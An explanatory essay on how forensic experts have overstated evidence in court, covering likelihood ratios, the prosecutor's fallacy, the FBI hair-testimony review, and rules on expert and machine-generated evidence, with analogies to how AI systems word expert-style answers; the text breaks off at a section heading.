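# What forensic testimony reform teaches about how AI systems should state the strength of evidence

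## Forensic conclusions, likelihood ratios and expert-style AI answers

In a forensic comparison, an examiner looks for similarities and differences between the features of two items, then gives an opinion on whether the items came from the same source. One item, such as a hair, fingerprint, bullet or shoe mark, comes from a crime scene or a victim, and its origin is in question. The other comes from a known source, such as the suspect's head, finger, gun or shoe. PCAST (2017), a council of scientists and engineers that advised the US president, called these techniques "feature-comparison methods".

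The wording of forensic examiners' opinions has been disputed for decades. Many examiners told courts that a hair or fingerprint "matched" with a certainty that no study supported, and the FBI eventually reviewed its hair examiners' old testimony for that reason. Statisticians and forensic scientists proposed using likelihood ratios instead, and psychologists began to test how lay people interpret each wording. AI systems now answer medical, legal and financial questions in much the same style as an expert witness, so the companies that build them also have to choose among wordings.

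*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) includes in the audience for a forensic opinion not only judges and juries but also prosecutors deciding whether to bring a case and defence lawyers weighing a plea deal. Few of these people could do the comparison themselves, which is why courts listen to examiners. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, explains that witnesses there may not normally give opinions, but experts may when the court needs information that is probably outside its own knowledge.

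An opinion about source is also narrower than it may sound. An examiner who links a shoe to a mark on a windowsill has addressed only what made the mark. Whether the suspect climbed through the window is a question about activity, and whether doing so was burglary is a legal question that the Regulator leaves to the court.

### Seven ways to word one finding

Suppose the mark on that windowsill agrees in pattern, size and wear with a shoe from the suspect's home. The examiner could report this in any of the following ways, adapted from the forms Morrison and colleagues collect.

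| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Categorical conclusion | "The suspect's shoe made the mark." |
| Vague phrase | "The mark is consistent with the suspect's shoe." |
| Certainty phrase | "To a reasonable degree of scientific certainty, the suspect's shoe made the mark." |
| Probability of a common source | "It is 95% probable that the suspect's shoe made the mark." |
| Random-match probability | "One shoe in 1,000 would show the same features." |
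| Likelihood ratio | "This agreement is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's shoe made the mark than if another shoe did." |
| Verbal scale | "The findings give strong support to the suspect's shoe over another shoe." |

A categorical conclusion does not express a degree of support. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's definition, the examiner holds that one explanation is true and that the observations would be impossible under any alternative. An exclusion is also a categorical conclusion, but it is often easier to defend. For example, a small shoe does not leave a mark four sizes larger.

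"Consistent with" goes to the other extreme and commits the examiner to almost nothing, because a mark that is consistent with one shoe may be just as consistent with thousands of others. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) describes a murder case, with details altered for privacy, in which an expert said a zipper pull tab from the defendant's backyard was consistent with the zippers on the victim's jacket. The man who ordered those zippers for the store that sold the jacket had ordered five million of them for the state in the year before the killing.

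The certainty phrase sounds more like a measurement, but it doesn't correspond to any agreed quantity, and Morrison and colleagues class it among the vague expressions.

An examiner who says it is "95% probable" that the suspect's shoe made the mark is giving the probability of an explanation. Random-match probabilities and likelihood ratios are instead based on how probable the observed agreement would be if one explanation or another were true. The two kinds of statement look alike in English, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble.

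### The likelihood ratio

Call the finding E, here the agreement between mark and shoe. Call H1 the hypothesis that the suspect's shoe made the mark, and H2 the hypothesis that some other shoe did. Then

likelihood ratio = P(E | H1) ÷ P(E | H2)

where P(E | H1) is the probability of the finding if H1 is true. A ratio above 1 favours H1 and a ratio below 1 favours H2. At exactly 1 the finding is useless for choosing between them, however striking it looks. The ratio is a measure of evidential strength, meaning how far a finding should move belief between two competing explanations.

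The random-match probability, the chance that an item picked at random from the relevant population would show the same features, is the denominator of this fraction. Morrison and colleagues explain that it can stand in for the whole fraction only when the features are either present or absent and the same source shows the same ones every time, as with a clean DNA profile from a single person. The numerator is then 1, and a random-match probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Most evidence varies more than this. A shoe, for example, leaves different marks in mud and on tile. If the suspect's shoe would leave the observed features only half the time, the numerator is 0.5 and the likelihood ratio falls to 500, although the random-match probability is still 1 in 1,000.

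The two hypotheses can be about an activity instead of a source. In an example from the University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty*, the number of fibres recovered gives 50 times more support to an activity having happened in the living room than in the bedroom.

Often nobody has the data to calculate such a figure, or the examiner worries that jurors will take it as more precise than it is. The examiner can instead use a verbal scale, a table that assigns phrases to ranges of likelihood ratios. According to SWGDAM, a US working group on forensic DNA methods, Ian Evett suggested one in 1987 to help courts and other lay people, with grades running from limited to very strong support. The phrases and boundaries are conventions that differ from scale to scale. In a scale that Morrison and colleagues base on European guidance, "much more probable" covers likelihood ratios from 1,000 to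 10,000. In the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, the same phrase covers 100 to 1,000. The Regulator wants experts to show the court the whole scale along with the phrase, and calls it illogical to work back from a phrase to a number.

### Prior odds, posterior odds and the prosecutor's fallacy

A likelihood ratio does not give the probability that the suspect's shoe made the mark. That depends as well on how probable it was before anyone made the comparison. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds (odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 1 in 5, or 20%):

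posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of H1 against H2 before the finding comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

If 10,000 other shoes in a town could have made the mark, and no other evidence makes any of them more or less likely than the suspect's to have made it, the prior odds that the suspect's shoe did are 1 to 10,000. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 turns these into posterior odds of 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. Counting gives the same answer. If one shoe in 1,000 shows these features, about ten of the 10,000 others will show them, so the suspect's shoe is one of about eleven that do.

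The prosecutor's fallacy is to read the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds. Someone who hears "1,000 times more probable" and concludes that the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the suspect has turned a probability of 9% into 99.9% on the same evidence. Thompson and Schumann (1987) described the error in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, a study of how undergraduates judged such evidence. Cuellar uses the formula to show that anyone who commits the fallacy has assumed, usually without noticing, that the prior odds equal 1. When that assumption is roughly right, the fallacy does little harm. The table keeps the likelihood ratio at 1,000 and changes only the number of other shoes.

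| Other possible sources | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability that the suspect's shoe made the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 to 100 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

Thompson and Schumann paired this error with the defence attorney's fallacy, which is to dismiss the evidence because other people would match too. In the town with 10,000 other shoes, the comparison narrowed the candidates from 10,001 shoes to about eleven, including the suspect's. That is far from proof, but investigators should still take it into account.

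In the zipper case, Cuellar guesses that the state held 100 times as many pull tabs of other kinds as of the victim's kind, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 101. A prosecutor could make that sound damning. But if every pull tab in the state is a candidate, the prior odds are 1 to 505 million, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 5 million. Cuellar warns that results like these may be sensitive to the guess. In this set-up, the guess changes the likelihood ratio but not the posterior odds, because doubling the number of other pull tabs roughly doubles the ratio and halves the prior odds. The victim's tab is still one among about five million of the same kind. Any other evidence against the defendant would change the prior odds, and therefore the posterior odds.

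### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which the forecast was "80% chance of rain", on about 30% of the "30%" days, and so on. It is a property of a long run of statements, and nobody can check it from a single one. (The Forensic Science Regulator also writes of the "calibration" of experts, but means something broader, including how far one examiner's opinions agree with another's.)

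A forecaster can be well calibrated with no evidence at all. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain every morning without looking at the sky is perfectly calibrated.

A calibrated probability already includes a prior. An "80%" means posterior odds of 4 to 1, which could come, for example, from even prior odds and a weak likelihood ratio of 4, or from prior odds of 1 to 250 and a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A reader who gets only the "80%" cannot tell how strong the evidence was.

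The difference between a likelihood ratio and a final probability matters when an answer is reused where the prior odds are different. Suppose a positive blood test is 20 times more probable in people with a certain disease than in people without it. In a specialist clinic where one patient in six has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 5. A positive result raises them to 4 to 1, so "80%" is a well-calibrated answer for those patients. Among the general public, where the prior odds are perhaps 1 to 1,000, the likelihood ratio is still 20, but a positive result raises the odds to only 1 to 50, or about 2%.

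A likelihood ratio contains no prior, so somebody else has to supply one. In court, the judge or jury does, having heard the rest of the evidence. Cuellar objects to examiners stating a probability of common source because they must take a view on matters outside their expertise to do so. But it is much disputed whether jurors can supply a prior and combine it with the ratio correctly.

### Expert-style answers from AI systems

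An expert-style answer is an AI system's reply to a question that people would otherwise take to a doctor, lawyer or other specialist. The best usage figures are for health. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, up from 230 million in the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* in January. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they include people who want a better exercise routine as well as people asking about a lab report.

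*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June. It found that 34% use chatbots for health. A quarter of all adults do so to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults turn to chatbots for health information at least once a month. In the Pew survey, 95% of those who use chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful, but that figure doesn't show how often the answers were right.

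Many of these questions have the same structure as the one about the shoe. For example, a woman tells an AI system that she has a raised liver enzyme and asks whether she has liver disease. The finding has competing explanations (disease, a new medicine, hard exercise the day before), and the prior odds of disease depend on her age, her drinking and many other facts she may not have mentioned. The system can reply that she has the disease, that the result is "consistent with" it, that it is 80% likely, or that such a result is several times more common in people who have it than in people who don't.

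A chatbot answering a user also resembles a forensic examiner testifying in court. Chatbots write fluently in a specialist's vocabulary whether or not a given statement is well supported, and a confident examiner can do the same. The reader is usually a lay person who asked because they did not know the answer, so they are poorly placed to notice an overstatement. They also cannot inspect the method. Some forensic conclusions rest on an examiner's accumulated experience, which the Forensic Science Regulator acknowledges even another expert cannot examine. A chatbot's answer comes from a neural network with billions of numerical settings, and if the user asks for reasons, the reply is more text from the same network. An AI system does differ from a witness in ways that affect how it should word its answers. Most obviously, it can ask the reader questions before answering.

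## Reviews of past testimony that overstated the evidence

The largest review of how forensic experts worded their opinions concerns microscopic hair comparison. In this method, an examiner puts a hair from a crime scene beside perhaps 50 hairs from a known person and compares more than 20 features, such as colour and structure. Hairs vary even on one head, and hairs from different people can look alike. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) explains that nobody knew how many people share a given set of features, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio was unknown. An examiner who found agreement could therefore say only that the suspect was one of an unknown number of people who might be the source.

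### The FBI's review of its hair testimony

Between 2009 and 2012, DNA tests helped to clear three men from Washington, DC: Donald Gates, Kirk Odom and Santae Tribble. A different FBI hair examiner had testified against each of them. In July 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases with the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) and the Innocence Project, which works to free innocent prisoners. NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* gives the three men's cases and a critical 2009 report from the National Academy of Sciences as reasons for the review. The department had already created a task force in 1996 to follow up overstated testimony by FBI laboratory examiners (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2014).

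The reviewers kept only convictions in which the hair evidence pointed to the defendant, the FBI had done the work before 2000, and nobody had tested the DNA. The results therefore don't cover acquittals or cases where the examiner said the hair was not the defendant's. The reviewers also needed a transcript, which is hard to get for a trial 15 or 30 years old. About 700 cases dropped out because police and prosecutors had not supplied information, according to Benzing, a reporter at the newsroom PublicSource.

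The parties first agreed in writing on what an examiner could properly claim. FBI scientists and lawyers tested these rules on 12 transcripts and then wrote guidance for reviewing the rest. Reviewers counted a transcript as erroneous if a single statement broke the rules, even if the examiner had added a caution elsewhere, such as "it's not an exact science". This standard was strict, and at least one of the statements they caught was about a side issue, a hair in storage that had become tangled with a thread. But the erroneous transcripts in the 2018 count average between four and five errors each.

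The four organisations announced the first results in April 2015, in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015). Cole and colleagues report the later totals below, which come from a study of root causes that the FBI commissioned from the firm ABS Group.

| | March 2015 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases involving hair comparison | 21,700 | 23,557 |
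| Cases that met the criteria | about 3,000 | 3,499 |
| Trial transcripts scored | 268 | 484 |
| Transcripts with an erroneous statement | 257 (96%) | 450 (93%) |
| Laboratory reports scored | not published | 1,729 |
| Reports with an erroneous statement | not published | 856 (50%) |

Of the 28 examiners in the 2015 results, 26 had given erroneous testimony or written an erroneous report. At least 35 of the 268 defendants received a death sentence, and reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of these defendants had already been executed, and five had died of other causes on death row. The FBI has never published the transcripts or case names, so outside researchers cannot check the scores.

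### Three kinds of overstatement

Some examiners named a single source. At Tribble's trial in 1980, an FBI examiner said that a hair from a stocking near the murder scene was identical to Tribble's and came from him. But a microscopic match only narrows the possible sources to a group of unknown size, and cannot identify one person within it. In Virginia in 1985, a state examiner, Elmer Gist, testified that a hair was unlikely to match anyone except Edward Honaker. When he later learned that Honaker had had a vasectomy, Gist said he would not have testified to so definite a match. The vasectomy changed nothing about the hair, so the hair alone could never have justified his conclusion. An AI system makes this mistake when a user describes a rash and it replies "This is shingles", although several other conditions could cause the same rash.

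Other examiners gave probabilities that no data supported. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, quote Arnold Melnikoff, director of Montana's state crime laboratory, at the trial of Jimmy Ray Bromgard. Melnikoff put the chance of a match at 1 in 100 each for head hair and pubic hair, and multiplied them to get 1 in 10,000. He had made up both figures. The multiplication would have been wrong even with good figures, because it requires the two matches to be independent, and people with dark hair on their heads are more likely than others to have dark pubic hair. In the extreme case, if everyone who matched on one also matched on the other, the combined figure would still be 1 in 100.

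Melnikoff's numbers also show how easy it is to commit the prosecutor's fallacy. In court, he described roughly a random-match probability, but two critiques of him, one by Garrett and Neufeld and one by Cole and colleagues, paraphrase it as the chance that the hair came from someone else.

Examiners also misused genuine research. At Calvin Scott's trial in Oklahoma in 1983, the examiner cited Canadian research to say that one person in 4,500 might have similar head hair. In New York that same year, another examiner had found clear differences between the crime-scene hair and Habib Abdal's. He explained them away by telling the court that one might have to look at 4,500 hairs from a single head to find a match. The figure helped to include Scott as a possible source of the hair and to avoid excluding Abdal, though both men were innocent. The FBI's reviewers also counted verbal probabilities,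 such as "only a very remote possibility" that the hair was someone else's, since these need supporting data just as numerical ones do. An AI answer such as "You have an 85% chance of winning this claim" has the same defect if the 85% isn't based on a count of comparable cases or a test of the system's earlier forecasts.

The last of the FBI's error types is citing past casework as proof of reliability. Nicholas Petraco, a retired New York detective, testified in the Central Park jogger case that he had looked at thousands of hair samples and had not seen two that matched exactly. Such experience does not establish an error rate of zero because, as Garrett and Neufeld point out, it comes from comparing samples that the examiner already knows are from different people, typically a female victim and a male suspect, whose hair can often be told apart by length alone. The question in court was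 whether one hair of unknown origin could resemble a stranger's, which is much harder to answer. Wisconsin Watch, a non-profit newsroom, adds that nobody can memorise every hair they have examined. An AI system would make the same appeal to experience if it told a user to trust its reading of a scan because it had learned from millions of medical images.

The FBI has not released counts for each error type, but Cole and colleagues infer from charts in the ABS Group study that unsupported probabilities were the most common. How testimony scores depends on who codes it and which passages they have. Cole and colleagues describe Petraco's hair testimony in the jogger case as "appropriate", while Garrett and Neufeld use it as an example of exaggeration.

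### Transcripts from the trials of innocent people

Garrett and Neufeld studied wrongful convictions instead of one laboratory's files. When they wrote, DNA tests had exonerated 232 people in the United States. They identified 156 whose trials included forensic testimony for the prosecution and obtained transcripts for 137. In 82 of these trials (60%), an analyst drew a conclusion that misstated the data or had no data to support it. The analysts came from 52 laboratories, practices or hospitals in 25 states. Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project, which had represented many of the defendants, but he and Garrett put the transcripts online so others could judge them.

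For hair alone, the figure was 25 of 65 trials, or 38%, far below the FBI's 96%. Differences between the samples could explain some of the gap. Most of the analysts in the study worked for state or local laboratories, and the study includes trials where the forensic evidence did not point to the defendant. Garrett and Neufeld also counted the word "match" as valid when it was used alone.

In 48 trials, analysts presented a finding that ruled nobody out as if it narrowed the field of suspects. This was their most common kind of error, and it isn't among the FBI's three. In the 1979 rape trial of Gary Dotson, the analyst found type B blood-group substances in a stain and told the jury that Dotson had type B blood, like 11% of white people. The 11% figure was accurate, but the victim also had type B blood, and her fluids alone could have produced the result, whoever left the semen. The jury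 heard a statistic that implies a likelihood ratio of about 9 (1 divided by 0.11), when the correct value was 1. An AI system can make the same error with an accurate statistic, for example by telling a user how rare a symptom is without noticing that a medicine the user takes would cause it anyway.

In 23 trials, analysts explained away results that favoured the defendant. Tests in Paul Kordonowy's case found a blood-group substance that neither he nor the victim had, and the analyst blamed bacteria. In 13 trials, analysts made arithmetic errors. Several halved the share of people with a given blood type because only men produce semen, although the type is equally common in men and women.

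Nearly all of these trials were for rape, and most took place in the 1980s. Garrett and Neufeld say that their sample cannot show how common invalid testimony was in ordinary cases.

### Wrong words, wrong conclusions and wrong verdicts

The 96% rate of erroneous testimony doesn't show how many of the hair comparisons were wrong. Cole and colleagues note that it is compatible with any rate of false associations from 0% to 100%. An examiner might exaggerate the evidence against the right person, and an examiner can truthfully say that a hair is "consistent with" an innocent person's.

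Morgan (2023), in *Forensic Testimony Archaeology*, tried to separate the two. He coded 1,391 forensic examinations from 732 wrongful convictions that the National Registry of Exonerations had linked to false or misleading forensic evidence. The National Institute of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023) gives the results by discipline, including these:

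| Evidence | Examinations | With any error | With a wrong identification or classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bite marks | 44 | 77% | 73% |
| Serology (mainly blood typing) | 204 | 68% | 26% |
| Hair | 143 | 59% | 20% |
| Fingerprints | 87 | 46% | 18% |
| DNA | 64 | 64% | 14% |

In the bite mark examinations, the conclusions were usually wrong, so better wording would have helped little. Most hair examinations with errors did not involve a wrong identification. The errors other than wrong identifications were not all problems of wording, because "any error" also covers lost evidence and mistakes by police and lawyers. None of these percentages is an error rate for a method, since every case in the sample had already gone wrong.

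The effect of the wording on verdicts is harder to determine. Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's rules, as far as they could reconstruct them, to 99 exonerations in which an examiner from outside the FBI had linked a hair to the defendant's side of the case. Only 39% contained erroneous testimony. In the rest, the examiner had said something the FBI would call appropriate, such as "similar" or "consistent with". Cole and colleagues conclude that appropriate testimony was just as damaging as erroneous testimony.

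Their count doesn't quite support that. If state examiners said "consistent with" at most trials, most wrongful convictions would involve that phrase even if it persuaded fewer jurors than a flat "match" did. Cole and colleagues also lacked full transcripts for about 70% of their cases, so they may have missed some overstatements. Their result does show that wrongful convictions can happen even when examiners use cautious wording.

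Five people who had sat on the jury that convicted Michael Blair of murder told a newspaper that the hair was the most compelling evidence against him. At Scott's trial, the jury had little evidence besides the hair, an anonymous phone call, and a description of the attacker's race and height. Hair evidence surely mattered in both cases, but nobody can tell from a transcript whether the jury would have decided differently if the examiner had said only that the hair "could have come from" the defendant.

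### Why examiners overstated

A few analysts, including Melnikoff, gave invalid testimony in several of the trials that Garrett and Neufeld read, but 61 of the 72 analysts who gave invalid testimony appear only once. ABS Group attributed the FBI's errors mainly to weak leadership and overconfidence among laboratory managers. Two former heads of the FBI's hair unit said in hindsight that they had lacked the training to answer a crucial question for jurors, which was how often different people's hair looks the same.

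Testifying at trial seems to have made examiners overstate the evidence more. The FBI's examiners did so in 93% of transcripts but only 50% of written reports. In Emerson Stevens's case, the examiner wrote in his report that a hair was like the victim's and could have come from her, then added at trial that it had "a unique pattern". Cole and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that examiners wanted to win, perhaps under pressure from prosecutors, though testimony is also longer than a report and gives more chances to overstate. Nobody has compared reports and testimony from the same cases on a large scale. If pressure was the cause, an AI system may also overstate when a user responds to a cautious answer with "But what do you really think it is?"

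Garrett and Neufeld found that opposing lawyers rarely questioned invalid claims in the testimony and rarely had their own expert, because courts routinely refused to pay for one. A person alone with a chatbot has no opposing lawyer to question its claims.

The right wording was available for most of this time. At a 1985 FBI symposium on hair comparison, a committee recommended "consistent with" as the strongest statement of association. At the same meeting, forensic scientist Peter DeForest objected to colleagues who wrote that two hairs could share an origin and then told juries about the thousands of hairs they had examined. The FBI did not formally adopt the committee's guidance. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the FBI's hair examiners had no written standards for explaining their results in court until 2012.

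## Official rules on what experts and AI systems may say in court

Some of the wording that overstated forensic evidence came from lawyers rather than examiners. For decades American lawyers asked forensic experts whether they held an opinion "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", and many experts came to believe that judges would not admit their testimony unless they said yes. Witnesses also testified to variants of the phrase, including ballistic, psychological and architectural certainty.

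### Where "reasonable scientific certainty" came from

The National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US attorney general, traced the term's history in *Testimony Using the Term "Reasonable Scientific Certainty"*. The idea began with doctors testifying in civil cases. Courts wanted to know how an injury would affect someone in later years, and they required the doctor to express some degree of certitude to keep out guesswork. A forensic examiner explains a past event instead, so the commission thought the wording had never suited forensic testimony.

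The earliest use of the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" that the commission could find is from Illinois in 1935, when a lawyer asked a witness whether he could determine with such certainty why a boat had capsized. No court had told the lawyer to use the phrase. In 1969 a federal appeals court wrote that judges should generally admit the evidence of a trained witness who bases an answer on what he believes to be reasonable scientific or engineering certainty. The court did not explain what such certainty meant or why a witness should have to believe he had it.

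The commission's main objection was that nobody has defined the phrase. Scientists have no common threshold for "reasonable" certainty, so the meaning depends on the witness. They also don't use the phrase in their own work. The commission quotes a 2012 expert group on fingerprint evidence, which observed that an astronomer who reports a new planet does not attach a degree of scientific certainty to it, and that a chemist has no table of such degrees for labelling a compound.

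The phrase is also hard to interpret alongside a probability. An examiner might hold "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty" that a bullet "probably" came from a certain gun, which gives jurors two degrees of confidence and no way to combine them. The commission also objected to "scientific" because it implies a status the discipline may not have earned, and to "reasonable" because it may remind jurors of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

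In *Burke v. Town of Walpole* (2005), a bite mark case, a federal appeals court had to decide what the phrase meant in an application for an arrest warrant. It adopted the meaning lawyers and judges commonly use, "more likely than not", or anything above 50%. The commission doubted that jurors would hear it that way and thought they were more likely to take it as 95%, or as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Posterior odds barely above 1 to 1 satisfy the first reading, while 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The commission cited no experiment for its guess about jurors, but the gap between the readings is a problem even if only some jurors make the mistake.

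### The case for keeping the phrase

People who went on using the phrase had practical reasons. In some places an appeals court had ruled that experts must use it, and elsewhere judges and lawyers believed that experts had to. An expert who left it out risked having the whole opinion excluded, however good the work behind it. Lawyers could also point to the phrase's definition in *Black's Law Dictionary*, which the court in *Burke* relied on. The phrase was also meant to keep out speculation, such as a doctor's testimony that a fall "could have" caused a back injury, which tells the jury very little.

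The last argument is the best one, but a witness who is guessing can still recite the phrase. Judges can screen out guesses better by asking what the opinion is based on. Hawaii's supreme court took roughly this position in 2014, after reviewing decisions from other states. It told trial judges not to require the phrase and left them free to exclude opinions based on speculation or mere possibility. The Federal Rules of Evidence have never required the phrase.

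The commission conceded that how sure an expert feels may matter in a particular case, and that this is a separate question from how likely the conclusion is to be true. The same distinction matters for an AI system, because its stated confidence is no guide to its accuracy until someone has compared the two.

### The ban and how far it reached

The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Use of the Term "Reasonable Scientific Certainty"* (2016) asked the attorney general to have the Justice Department's lawyers, laboratories and medical examiners stop using the phrase unless a judge required it. It also asked that the lawyers argue in court that the phrase is unnecessary and misleading. On 22 March 2016 the commission voted to make these requests, with 86% in favour, 7% against and 7% abstaining. It had no replacement ready and wanted the committees that write forensic standards to develop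 one. In the meantime, it suggested that experts describe the examination, the uncertainty in the data, and the basis and limits of their opinion.

The department responded on 6 September 2016. It told its laboratories to review their policies so that examiners would not use the phrase or similar ones in reports or testimony, and it told its prosecutors to avoid them as well. Both the request and the response made an exception for cases where a judge requires the words, and the prosecutors' instructions made another for cases where the law requires them. The phrase could therefore still be used in the courts that insisted on it. The instructions also applied only to federal employees and federal prosecutors, while most of the analysts whose trial testimony Garrett and Neufeld studied had worked for state or local laboratories.

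Seven months later, in April 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions let the commission's charter lapse. It had adopted 43 documents. *The National Commission on Forensic Science* (Epstein, 2018) quotes a statement from the National District Attorneys Association applauding the closure. The prosecutors complained that the commission had too few state and local practitioners, that the defence side dominated it and that it had produced nothing of significance for forensic science. Epstein, a law professor who sat on the commission, confirms part of the complaint, writing that experts in disciplines such as fingerprints and firearms were notably absent from the membership. He sees an advantage in that, because those disciplines had always defined their own standards and now had to face chemists, physicists and a statistician. It also meant that the examiners who would have to change their wording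 had little say in the new wording.

It is hard to establish whether the commission changed practice. Epstein's verdict is "some of each", meaning some real improvements, a changed conversation and significant failures. He admits that his evidence is partly anecdotal, partly intuitive and partly speculative, although the commission wanted forensic opinions to rest on data. He is harsher about judges and describes their record on forensic evidence as a history of abdication.

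### What examiners may say instead

In 2018 the Justice Department began publishing rules for each forensic discipline, called Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports. Under the fingerprint rules, an examiner may report a "source identification", a "source exclusion" or an inconclusive result. The examiner may not claim to have excluded every other person in the world, say that the method has a zero error rate, or cite the number of comparisons they have done in their career as a measure of accuracy. They may use the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" only if a judge or the law requires it.

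These prohibitions closely match the record of past testimony. Citing casework as proof of reliability was one of the error types in the FBI's hair review. Epstein recounts how the FBI linked a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, and withdrew the identification only after Spanish police found that the print belonged to an Algerian man. He notes that the FBI continued to claim zero error afterward, and he cites a 2009 court decision that records a witness's testimony that the error rate for fingerprint identifications is zero.

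Critics, including Simon Cole, the lead author of the study of hair testimony and exonerations, have replied that "source identification" is the old claim under a new name. They argue that if this finger made the mark, no other finger did, so an examiner who asserts the first also asserts the second, even if the rules forbid saying so. The department's answer is to define a source identification as an examiner's opinion, reached by induction from the features. It means that the examiner would not expect to see the same arrangement in a print from somebody else. It is not supposed to be a statement of fact or to rest on the idea that every fingerprint is unique.

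Anyone who reads the definition can see that difference, but a juror who hears only "I identified the defendant's finger as the source" can hardly be expected to infer it. The term is also categorical, so an examiner reports a "source identification" both for an excellent print and for one that barely passed the examiner's threshold. An AI developer could easily repeat the mistake. A system trained never to write "certainly" or "without doubt" could still write "This is shingles" without indicating how strong the evidence was.

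Federal Rule of Evidence 702 regulates expert testimony more broadly than a list of phrases does. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. But many courts had treated these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts amendments. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 therefore made explicit in the rule that a party calling an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement.

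The amendment also changed the last requirement. Previously the expert had to have applied the method reliably, and now the opinion itself must reflect a reliable application. An examiner can do a comparison properly and still overstate the result in court, so the new text gives judges a basis for limiting the claim. In its note to the rule, the committee advises forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty, or of a reasonable degree of scientific certainty, if their method is subjective and so open to error. It also wants judges to get an estimate of the error rate where possible. But the note allows testimony to a particular degree of certainty where the law itself requires it.

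Some courts had already been limiting claims. In *United States v. Glynn* (2008), which the National Commission on Forensic Science describes, a federal judge in New York concluded that a firearms examiner would seriously mislead the jury by claiming a match "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty". The judge let the examiner testify "in terms of 'more likely than not,' but nothing more". Maryland's highest court set a different limit in *Abruquah v. State* (2023), a murder case in which an examiner had said without qualification that bullets from the scene came from the defendant's revolver. The court held, four to three, that the research did not support an unqualified statement. It said the examiner could have testified about whether the marks were consistent with that gun, and the defendant got a new trial.

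Both courts removed an overstatement, but neither replacement states the strength of the evidence. Whether "more likely than not" is true depends partly on how many other guns could have fired the bullet, as in the example of the shoes in the town, and the examiner cannot determine that number from the marks alone. "Consistent with" avoids this problem only by leaving out the degree of support.

### AI output without an expert

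Rule 702 applies to AI when a human expert relies on it, so a radiologist who uses a program to read a scan has to justify that reliance. The rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the program's output without an expert. The party can have the output certified as a genuine computer record, or it can call a witness who merely "pressed the button", in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' phrase, such as an officer who ran a face through a recognition system but does not know how it works.

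In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707. Under the version it published for comment, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert had to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if a human giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. The output of "simple scientific instruments" was exempt. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's commentary, gives the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report in a malpractice case that concludes, as an expert witness might, that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

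The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. The comment period closed in February 2026. Of the 59 written comments submitted by the deadline, three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many critics objected to the rule's scope. "Machine-generated" could include emails, faxes and a plain copy of a phone's contents, and it was unclear which instruments counted as "simple". A more serious objection was that lawyers could learn how to use AI without an expert from the conditions the rule set for doing so. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, shared the rule's goals but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Others wanted standards written specially for AI. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, answered that the same output would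 then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

The committee's members and critics also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. One witness had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, according to testimony that U.S. Courts (2026) published for a January hearing. The Justice Department likewise called the problem anticipatory and told the committee it would rather have no Rule 707 at all. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. The civil liberties group ACLU and the New York City Bar Association agreed that the problem was current. Both accounts can be right, because many rulings on evidence never appear in a published opinion. In criminal cases, the burden would often fall on the prosecution, as the party offering the AI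 output.

Owens gave a useful test for what the rule ought to cover. Software that copies everything on a phone may need no expert. But if someone then uses an AI tool to infer from the copy who the key contacts were, the tool is doing an analyst's work, and the court should examine its output as it would an analyst's opinion.

### The May 2026 redraft

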